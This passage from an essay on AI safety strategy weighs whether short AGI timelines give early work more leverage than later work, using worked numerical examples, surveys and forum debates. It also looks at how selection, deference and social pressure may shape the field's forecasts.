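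Most work is of some use in both cases, and this can change the answer a lot. If the early work keeps half its usefulness when AI arrives late, it needs only 1.5 times the leverage. If it keeps two thirds, it needs no advantage at all. But the late work may also be of some use if AI arrives early. Write f for the share of its usefulness that the early work keeps in the late case, and g for the share that the late work keeps in the early case. Then

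leverage needed = 3 × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − g).

When f and g are equal, the answer is again three, so overlap helps the early work only if that work transfers better than the late work.

Greenblatt expects work on early scenarios to transfer pretty well to later ones and do little harm there, and he expects work aimed at later scenarios to transfer less well in practice. If f is 0.5 and g is 0.1, the early work needs about 1.7 times the leverage. He doesn't offer measurements, but his claim is plausible for work such as monitoring AI agents, where a team that builds a crude system this year can improve it for a decade.

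Another reader doubted the part about harm, writing that Anthropic and others argue that AI may come soon, so they should get to the frontier of AI development and work out safety there, and that they then advance the frontier. If work justified by an early date makes things worse when AI would otherwise have come late, f is negative. At f = −0.5 and g = 0, the early work would need 4.5 times the leverage. A third person objected that nothing anyone says affects what the companies do. That seems too strong, since people choose whether to work for the companies and whether to fund them.

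If work is equally useful at any date, the forecast doesn't matter. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier development, makes this case in *Enough about AI timelines*, arguing that a plan is probably too finicky if every small change in the forecast affects it. That is sensible advice about small changes, but a pause in 2026 would be hard to justify if AGI were 44 years away.

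### Should you get the master's degree?

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post on the blog of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that.

If AI arrives on the median date, the end of 2033, she would achieve as much in seven years of work without the degree as in five years with it, at 1.4 times the effect. But AI could arrive well before or after 2033, and tlevin thinks it makes more sense to ask when important decisions about AI will be made than when AI will arrive, since those decisions will come both before and after any milestone. Greenblatt endorsed roughly the distribution below in a conversation with tlevin, but the leverage figures are tlevin's own.

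| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

A simple version of the sum counts each year's work only towards decisions made in the same period. Before the leverage weighting, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. After the weighting, the degree scores 1.4 × (24 + 19) = 60 and starting immediately scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87, so she should skip the degree.

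The multipliers come from median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But the conclusion holds even with a multiplier well below three. In the simple version, skipping the degree is the better choice if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times the later figure, because the two years of missed work are worth nearly as much as the degree adds. If the degree's boost were 100% instead of 40%, the threshold would rise to three. The multiplier therefore matters much more for someone considering an unusually valuable qualification than for the imaginary policy student.

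### Is success worth the same at every date?

The calculations so far give a reduction in risk the same value whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. All three dates were less than twenty years away when they wrote, so even the latest scenario fits the short-timelines premise.

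In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first, and rapid software improvements drive further progress. Governments have barely started using AI, there is no binding international agreement, and safety funders have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it. By 2035, the world has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. In the later scenarios, AI probably improves more slowly once research is automated, because whatever delayed its arrival is likely to slow further progress too.

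Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good:

- benefit from preventing an AI takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one;
- benefit from improving the future in other ways = improvement in its value × chance of avoiding takeover.

Preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less if the humans who stay in charge then wreck the future themselves, for instance through a coup. The usual leverage argument leaves this out because it is based only on the reduction in the chance of takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how well the future would go without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. In every cell, Taylor's figure comes first.

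| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
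| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates of the risk from concentrated power show how a middle date can be best. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in the 2027 scenario and 30% in the 2035 one, and the chance that such an advantage leads to extreme concentration of power at 50%. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage at 85% in 2027 and 55% in 2035, and the risk that a coup follows at 22% and 10%. The total danger is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, in 2027, and 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 21%, in 2035. The danger from China rises by 10 percentage points, but the danger from an American coup falls by about 13.

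For both researchers, then, the future without a takeover is worth most in the 2035 scenario, 29% more than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's. Somebody who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Taylor's future is also worth 93% more in 2035 than in 2045, according to the note. (Her four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would make the gap about 75%. The order of the three dates stays the same.)

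Even after a correction of 29% or 54%, the threefold leverage in tlevin's example would still be about twofold. Taylor and MacAskill similarly think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early scenario. They reach a different conclusion for funders, because money can grow in the meantime, there will be more projects to spend it on, and a slower transition might let funders pay for research by large numbers of AIs that people can control. In their note, they estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. This favours funders who can wait and spend the larger sum, but it also means that an extra researcher in 2035 would join a larger community.

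For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, the note tentatively favours the 2045 scenario. An AI takeover is less likely to spoil their work then, because safety research will have had longer to develop and institutions more time to react. This isn't certain, because today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and a later AI might not be built that way. Safety researchers may also have less influence by then, particularly if governments or Chinese companies run the leading projects. Greenblatt says the objection he finds most sympathetic is much the same. He agrees that the case for concentrating on early dates is weaker if a large share of the field's work should go towards better futures and that work has more leverage later, but he doesn't currently believe either condition holds.

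The numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of them as guesses whose reasoning they can't spell out, and write that they might easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. Before the exercise, they expected the future to look better the later AI came, but the growing chance of Chinese dominance changed their minds. A reader who disagrees with them about China could reverse the ranking without changing any assumptions about AI. Their more general point still holds, because anyone who compares leverage across dates has to estimate how valuable success would be at each date.

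### Toby Ord and the five-year book

Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anybody to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that forecasters' own probability distributions are wide. He concludes that people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones, and should plan for the whole range. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, Ord's median was still 2038, but he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

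Ord's best example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect, counting the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. He used to think there wasn't time for another one. But he puts only a one-in-five chance on transformative AI in the next five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if time were no issue. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he thinks it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

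The 80% accounts only for the chance of being too late. Ord also says that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than lateness. Suppose leverage during the next five years is three times what it is afterwards. A project that matures at once then scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while the book still scores 0.8. To match the quick project, the book must be 1.75 times as good, up from 1.25 times when only probability is counted.

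Greenblatt's probabilities make the book look much worse. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If full automation were the deadline, and leverage before it were again three times higher, the book would have to be four times as good as the quick project. Four is probably too high, because full automation may come before the changes that Ord has in mind. But even if Ord and Greenblatt agreed on the method and the leverage, they could still give a would-be author opposite advice, because Ord's probability is 20% and Greenblatt's is 50%.

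Ord's other reason for taking late dates seriously is that the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and other companies may lead AI. American export controls on chips may have backfired by giving China thirteen years to build its own industry. Unemployment might be above 10%, and public opinion about AI might be very strong. So Ord wants people to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less excited about plans that fit today's companies and politicians. He looks for things that would be valuable under many conditions, like a trained group of people or a new field. In the argument about targeting, Greenblatt treats the unfamiliarity of a later world as a reason to work on the near one, because researchers aiming at 2040 have to guess at the conditions.

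Ord gives examples from his own circle of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told him about a new field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that slow projects can have enormous benefits. They are weak evidence of how often that happens, because Ord picked successes, and including the organisations that folded after three years would lower the average.

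### Hedging or betting?

Ord thinks the wider world does too little to prepare for an early arrival. He worries that the safety community, however, may be betting on one, leaving almost nothing for the case where AI takes longer. He thinks it should only hedge, by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would warrant.

As more people work on early scenarios, the best opportunities run out and leverage falls, so the field may do better to divide its effort even if early work starts with the highest probability times leverage. If each doubling of the effort on a scenario brings the same gain, the best division is in proportion to each scenario's probability times leverage. On tlevin's numbers, that means 44% for decisions before 2029 and 56% for later ones, even though tlevin argues for giving early dates extra weight. By that standard, a field that spent 90% of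 its effort on the next two years would be betting on an early arrival.

Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort between early and later dates. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that somebody analyse it, but for now people report impressions. Ord isn't sure that the field has gone too far towards early dates, and tlevin isn't sure that its division of effort is far from the weighted shares. A reader of the forum version of Taylor and MacAskill's note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, thought the community gave significantly too little priority to later dates, perhaps because of social biases. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has also complained about the balance of effort.

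In a reply to Ord, Michael Dickens said the opposite, that the field hedges too little against early arrival. He thinks too much work goes into solving alignment and not enough into delaying AI. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to have solved alignment by then, so the prospect of an early date should make people more eager to delay it. He had already made a related argument about other problems in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). Research agendas on AI welfare, misuse and the gradual loss of human influence usually propose more research, but he says almost none of the reports he has seen address how anyone would solve these problems if AI came soon.

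Dickens and Ord may both be right, because they are counting different things. Ord would count a researcher who spends two years on a technique for today's models as working on an early scenario, while Dickens would say she is still relying on having enough time for research to succeed. A field full of such researchers could neglect both the slow projects that Ord wants and the campaign for delay that Dickens wants. Counting researchers by the date they have in mind wouldn't reveal this, so any analysis of the kind Delaney proposes would also have to record what must go right for each project to succeed.

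People who share the same forecast can still reasonably focus on different arrival dates. Delaney suggests that people at frontier AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate more on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. This makes sense because a student's work will mostly mature later, while an insider's influence may not last.

### Can later AI finish the work?

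Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research people would need decades to complete may still be worth starting, even if advanced AI arrives much sooner. If AI becomes able to do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on. If they have a half-developed theory, they can direct the AI to it. Otherwise they must rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov is thinking especially of agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

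In terms of the sum, Nesov is saying that unfinished work still counts for more than zero, and how much more makes a big difference. Suppose again that early arrival has a 25% chance and three times the leverage. A theory that people would finish only in time for a late arrival gets 0.75 from the late case. If the unfinished version is worth a tenth of the complete one, the early case adds 0.25 × 3 × 0.1, or 0.075. If it is worth half, the early case adds 0.375. One reader who disagreed with Nesov guessed that an early date makes this research about ten times less useful. In that case, early arrival adds only a small bonus, and people should justify the work mainly by later dates. Nesov makes a stronger claim, that the case for the work doesn't crucially depend on late arrival being likely.

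The handover can also fail in several ways. Another commenter pointed out that somebody has to choose to pursue the research, so an agenda that the leaders of AI companies don't respect may never get any of their AI researchers. A third replied that the leaders hardly matter as long as at least one company sells access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, because outsiders can then run the research themselves. But companies might stop selling access if the models became too dangerous to release or more profitable to keep, and they could reserve most of their computing power for themselves. If progress had sped up enough, a model 90 days behind the best one might also be far weaker.

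People also have to trust the AI that takes over the work, and check what it produces. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research may contain mistakes that human reviewers are bad at noticing, and this concern applies fully to an abstract theory that no human has finished. A mistaken human theory could also do damage, by sending thousands of AI researchers in the wrong direction. The reader who proposed the factor of ten added that theorists have an obvious motive to like Nesov's argument, because it lets them carry on as before.

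A theorist who expects to hand the research over to AI in three years might start with different tasks from one who expects to work for thirty, even if they share an agenda. It would make sense for the first theorist to begin by working out how to tell a good result from a bad one, and by writing up the aims clearly enough for others to take them seriously. Projects that mainly need a lot of programming could wait until AI can do the programming cheaply.

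### What if the plan has the wrong date?

Someone who plans for transformative AI in 2040 has no second chance if it arrives in 2029. Her PhD might be half finished, her book still with the publisher, and the officials she hoped to influence not yet promoted. If she had planned for 2029 instead and nothing had happened by 2030, she could make a new plan. This asymmetry is a good argument for doing urgent work first and leaving the rest until later.

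Planning for an early arrival works badly for projects that take years. A funder might turn down every project longer than three years because AI may arrive within three. If it hasn't arrived by 2041, she will have paid for five rounds of short projects and founded no field, though each refusal looked reasonable at the time. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need time to rise. They agree that work on early scenarios builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but they deny that people can put off all the work for later scenarios without losing anything.

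Ord warns against choosing whichever plan would cause the least regret, which the podcast summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists among the common mistakes. He says he would be kicking himself if he wrote the book and AI arrived in year four. But he puts only a one-in-five chance on that, and a plan designed to avoid that regret could give up much more in the other four cases. He is just as critical of governments that treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely.

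Publicly committing to an early date can also damage credibility if the date passes. Ord notes that academics hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction rather than an illustrative scenario. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A reader of Ord's essay asked why the group hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, and feared that the public would dismiss them as tech people who are always wrong.

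One of the scenario's co-authors answered that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the draft was nearly finished by the time he changed his mind. The co-author thought an early date was fine if the forecaster considered it plausible and was open about how likely other dates were. Someone else argued that leading figures in AI should warn people about serious risks that could come sooner than expected, even if those risks probably won't come that soon.

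A failed prediction does damage only if AI is late, and it hurts people who will still need others to listen to them. Ord fears that by 2035, those working on catastrophic risk could have lost much of their influence because the changes they talked about hadn't come. If AI is early, nobody will care that the forecast was a year off, but a warning that people ignored because it sounded vague will have been wasted. Ord suggests trying to avoid both problems by telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. The reader who had asked about the 2027 date thought this might work on policymakers, but less well on his friends.

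## How much of the agreement comes from selection, deference and social pressure?

None of the 59 attendees in the 2026 summit survey gave a median year for AGI later than 2045. They could agree this closely even if few of them had weighed the evidence. People who expect AGI late may not join the field, newcomers may copy the dates of people they admire, and doubters may keep quiet. Or most attendees may have looked at the same results and drawn much the same conclusion.

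These explanations make different predictions. If selection is the cause, people already had short timelines when they entered AI safety and need not have changed them since. If people are deferring, their timelines should cluster around those of a few well-known forecasters and shift when those forecasters change their minds. If social pressure is the cause, people should give shorter timelines in public than in anonymous surveys. If people are responding to evidence, outsiders who study the same results should shorten their timelines too.

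### Who joins and who stays

People who expect AGI to arrive late have less reason to join the field, and less reason to stay if a better job comes up. A difference in how often people join can by itself produce a large majority with short timelines. Suppose 1,000 people with the right skills consider working on AI safety, and half of them have short timelines. If 10% of that half join and only 2% of the other half do, 50 of the 60 recruits (83%) have short timelines, although nobody has changed their mind. If 5% of the recruits with short timelines and 20% of the others then leave each year, the share reaches about 92% after five years.

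A young field quickly takes on the opinions of its recruits. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that only about 40% of the alignment researchers in its sample had been involved for two years or more. Most of the rest must have arrived since about the start of 2022, as expectations about AI timelines were shifting.

The available data on selection are old, and they concern people trying to build AGI rather than people trying to make it safe. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted predictions collected by MIRI into those from AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, then compared people with the same optimism rank within their groups. In predictions made since 2000, the most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates about five years earlier than the most optimistic of the other AI researchers.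 Among the least optimistic, the gap was at least sixty years. Futurists resembled the AGI researchers, and everyone else gave dates at least a decade later than other AI researchers of the same rank.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups' predictions as a rough ceiling on the effect of selection, because the gaps may have other causes. AGI researchers may have known something that others didn't, or they may have fallen for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Some of each gap should arise because a group becomes more pessimistic when its optimists leave, but the group's average hardly changes if those who leave are a small fraction of it.

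The collection also has its own selection problem, because it includes only people whose predictions somebody recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. Anyone collecting predictions from the books would find only the five early ones.

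Selection may be weaker among safety researchers than among people building AGI. Engineers rarely spend their careers on a machine they think nobody can build in their lifetime, but people can join the safety field because the stakes are high, even if they think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Karnofsky made this kind of argument in 2016 for funding work on AI risk.

Two LessWrong readers agreed that selection into safety work and the leading AI companies is heavy, but disagreed about how to weigh it against expertise. One thought that people working on how to reach general AI should know more about it than researchers improving narrow systems, just as people working on flight before the Wright brothers probably forecast it better than the public did. The other had warned against using the Wrights as the comparison, because we choose them knowing that they succeeded. A fair comparison would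 include every inventor who was sure of flying soon and never did.

### Whose dates are people repeating?

Sam Clarke worried in October 2022 that only a small fraction of the people who reported AI timelines had tried to work them out themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke suspects that people treat one another's dates as independent evidence when the dates all come from the same ten or so people. This could make people overconfident and lead groups who talk mostly among themselves to settle on a date for no good reason.

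Suppose Priya thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and a forecaster's argument gives her good reason to double the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If she then hears the same conclusion from four colleagues and doubles the odds again for each one, she ends up at 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all four got it from the forecaster, she should have stayed at 67%.

The same problem affects a poll. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n of their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

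effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is the correlation between people's errors, 59 people count as about 15 independent forecasters when ρ is 0.05, fewer than 5 when it is 0.2, and just under 2 when it is 0.5. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. Nobody knows what ρ is for forecasts of AGI dates. Errors can be correlated because people copy each other, but also because they read the same misleading benchmark and make the same mistake.

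In Clarke and McCaffary's later survey, *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. The results were much the same when first choices counted for three points, second choices for two and third choices for one.

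There were even fewer separate sources than names. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, three of the five most popular people, in one cluster with the biological anchors report because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments.

Anyone could answer the survey, and Clarke and McCaffary think the respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. People who volunteer for a survey about deference may have thought about the subject more than most. The survey recorded the order of the names but not how much weight respondents gave each one. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they had to check a borrowed opinion before counting it as their own.

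Readers suspected that the survey understated deference. Some of the people named less often may themselves have been following Cotra or Yudkowsky, and it is flattering to claim a view of one's own. One respondent, who thought they had probably claimed this, later said their answer reflected confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions partly picked up from the people around them.

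But the people at the top of the list disagreed with each other. The same respondent remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away. Copying them would have produced two clusters of dates, one much later than the summit's median of 2033. Deference can explain how the early dates spread, but not why they spread further than the later ones. The survey also closed before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of whom people follow now.

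In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski writes that his views on timelines over the previous few years had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after time with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after time with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. He had since moved more firmly towards early dates, partly because OpenAI's o1 model showed him that companies could change methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. *AI 2027* also persuaded him that AI doesn't need to improve at everything, as long as it keeps improving at the skills that speed up AI research.

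Demski's friends presumably gave him arguments as well as dates, so he wasn't simply copying them. But if his median could move by decades depending on whom he spent time with, the arguments on each side were probably too weak to settle the question for him. A researcher in an office full of people like Kokotajlo may never get a visit from someone like Benson-Tilsen. One reader of Clarke's post described how people can defer without noticing. Somebody says that AI is a few years away for certain technical reasons, and the listener thinks she is judging the reasons when she is trusting the speaker. She also may not ask whether the speaker would have mentioned any counterarguments, or how she came to be talking to this person rather than a sceptic.

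Another reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a particular threshold, which they said they had heard from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen were right to believe him, but anyone who counted them as independent sources would have been just as confident if he had been wrong.

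Groups can also shift their views away from those of people they distrust. A third reader suggested that when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't produce AGI, people in AI safety who don't take him seriously may respond by expecting AGI even sooner.

Benson-Tilsen says that people who are confident of early dates mostly fail to spell out certain steps in their reasoning when he asks them to. Someone who faced a similar charge in another discussion answered that most of their views on timelines came from other people's ideas, which they had considered and judged plausible. That seems a fair defence, since few people could work out everything they believe from scratch. But judging an argument plausible is less demanding than looking for its weakest step, and one bad step in a popular argument could mislead everyone who checked it only quickly.

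### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The 2024 alignment survey by Berg and colleagues at the technology company AE Studio is the best evidence that people in the field misjudge one another's timelines. About 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, then rated how much they thought the alignment community agreed with it.

Most respondents did not expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, but they thought the community did. They also wrongly thought that others saw work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research, and they overestimated how highly the field values intelligence by a factor of about two and a half. Yet they were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they weren't simply bad at judging their colleagues' views.

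The error concerned very short timelines, so the typical respondent wasn't necessarily a sceptic. Someone who in early 2024 gave AGI a 40% chance by 2029 and had a median of 2031 would have had a short timeline by the definition used here, but could honestly say that she didn't expect AGI within five years.

A mistaken impression of how many researchers expect AGI soon can sustain itself. Suppose 35 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years and 65 don't. If 80% of the 35 talk about it in public but only 20% of the 65 do, a listener hears 28 people who expect it soon and 13 who don't. She concludes that about two thirds of the field have very short timelines, when only about a third do. If she doesn't expect AGI soon herself, she may now feel out of step and say less, which makes the next listener's sample even more lopsided. This can happen without anyone punishing dissent, because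 people who think the world will change by 2029 have more to say about it.

It is unknown whether anything like this happened in 2024. The survey didn't ask whether respondents had kept quiet, softened their views, or changed a project to fit in. Some may have taken "the community" to mean the forecasters and essayists they read rather than other alignment researchers, and may have judged that louder group correctly. The sample may also be misleading. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong. If researchers with the shortest timelines were too busy to fill in the form, respondents may have judged the field's views correctly even though the sample didn't reflect them.

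The result also counts against the strongest claims about conformity. These researchers thought the majority expected AGI within five years, but most of them didn't report expecting it that soon themselves. The survey is now more than two years old, though, and it can't show whether their own estimates were stable or moving towards the supposed majority view.

### The accusation of a scam

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that short timelines were in effect a scam. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within twenty years. It said many of its reasons were secret because revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

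Taylor thought money led people to predict earlier dates. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, but it had not simulated a human brain by then. She thought fear of a rival had a similar effect. When Japan set out in 1982 to build intelligent machines, American companies formed a consortium to compete, and the Defense Department began its own large programme. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get more government support.

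Taylor also argued that AI researchers treated critics in ways that protected predictions of early AGI. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time couldn't lead to AGI, he found that AI researchers at his own university didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. In 2018, researchers told Marcus to offer his own solutions, or to make his case at conferences instead of in magazines. Taylor objected that if critics must bring an alternative plan for building AGI, every criticism will come with a new reason to expect AGI soon.

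She didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and she accepted that AGI might arrive within twenty years. Many readers therefore objected to the word "scam", which suggests deliberate fraud. A more damaging objection was that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. A few vivid stories of bias shouldn't change anyone's mind if they would be as easy to find in an honest field as in a corrupt one.

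Taylor had quoted the computer scientist Zachary Lipton criticising Marcus. Lipton replied that the quotation lacked context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was, and Taylor added a note pointing readers to his reply. So at least one of the critics she cited disliked how Marcus argued but did not want to defend early dates for AGI.

Others replied that pressure among AI researchers in 2019 favored long timelines, which were the respectable view. A commenter listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far off. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, feared that hype would cause another.

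Yudkowsky had made a related argument two years earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, using a psychology experiment in which smoke fills a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of students responded. Yudkowsky took this to show that people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort, and he thought the same fear kept people from acting on AGI. Some people with short timelines did keep quiet in those years, including the Open Philanthropy advisers who insisted on confidentiality in 2018.

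A professor seeking a research grant in 2019 had reason to sound cautious, while a safety nonprofit seeking a donation had reason to sound urgent. One reader doubted that business incentives mattered much, because most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, since they sell guidance on handling it. Because incentives differ between groups and change over time, they aren't enough to tell whether the average predicted date is too early or too late.

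Six years later, a commenter on Taylor's essay wrote that their own earlier view of AI's practical and economic impact had been far too pessimistic. The people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction. The essay may still have been right about their incentives, which are a good reason to give their word less weight but not to believe the opposite. The organisation's claim about AGI is still open because its twenty-year period runs until 2039.

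### Where were the arguments?

Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, raised a milder version of Taylor's complaint soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. He saw many people saying they expected AGI within about five years, and he asked for the strongest arguments. The ones he had found were mostly "I've thought about this a lot but won't explain", "people at the AI companies believe it", or a feeling based on recent progress. He contrasted this confidence with a poll at a 2024 machine learning workshop on AGI, where 16.6% of 138 researchers expected AGI within five years and 37% thought it would take more than twenty.

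The person who gave the most developed reply first estimated when AI systems would master a test of research engineering. They then estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap, such as the inability to handle long projects, large codebases and work with unclear feedback. By this method, AI could plausibly make AI research about five times as productive by the end of 2028. They had a longer version in a messy draft, which they hadn't finished because other work took priority. Another reader argued that nobody knows what AGI requires, so nobody can rule out its arrival in two to five years.

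So at least one detailed argument for an early date existed, and it was hard to find because the person who held it was busy, which is a more ordinary explanation than a scam. It also fits the secrecy that Taylor complained about, since an outsider can't tell a private argument from no argument. One reply to her essay suggested a partial solution, which was for forecasters to publish their full probability distribution and say how much of it depends on reasoning they won't share.

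The replies to Sotala don't show that most people with very short timelines got them from an argument like this. Some had probably followed such an argument closely, and others had only heard that someone had one.

### Did the evidence move everyone?

Public evidence explains some of the shift better than selection, deference or pressure. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved more than a decade earlier between 2022 and 2023. Most respondents had no connection to AI safety, so pressure within that field can hardly explain the change. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

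Forecasters who had already given dates changed them too. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which recommends work on AI risk, covers the forecasts of Samotsvety, a group of unusually successful forecasters. In 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, and its forecasts were considerably earlier than those it made in 2022. Selection can't easily explain why the same group changed its forecasts within a year, though it could explain why people who chose to study AI closely gave earlier dates than other forecasters. Samotsvety's members may have been responding to other people as well as to the technology, as Barnett said he was.

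Evidence explains the remaining gap less well. The LEAP experts could see the same models and benchmark results as the summit attendees, yet their dates were probably still about a decade later after allowing for definitions. Perhaps the attendees understand the evidence better, and the LEAP experts' low forecasts of short-term progress give that some support. But selection more naturally explains why no one at the summit gave a late date. Among the machine learning researchers who named a year in 2023, about 15% chose one at least fifty years away. Even if half of that 15% had since moved to earlier dates, a random sample of 59 of these researchers would include four or five with very late dates on average, and the chance of including none would be about 1%.

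### How to find out

| Explanation | People about to join the field | The same person over time | Informed people outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already have early dates | Little change | Later dates |
| Deference | Have the dates of whoever they read | Moves after a trusted forecaster moves | Follow other forecasters |
| Social pressure | Private dates may be later | Public date moves more than the private one | Little change |
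| Shared evidence | Have dates like those of others who know the evidence | Moves after surprising results | Move in the same direction |

Training programmes for new safety researchers could collect much of this evidence with little effort. They could ask every applicant for a probability distribution over AI timelines, then ask again two years later, including the people they turned down. Applicants who only just got in should resemble those who only just missed out. If the accepted group's dates then became earlier than the other group's, selection alone couldn't explain the difference, because entering the field would have changed their minds. Asking people who leave the field why they left, and what date they had at the time, would help show whether departures also select for shorter timelines.

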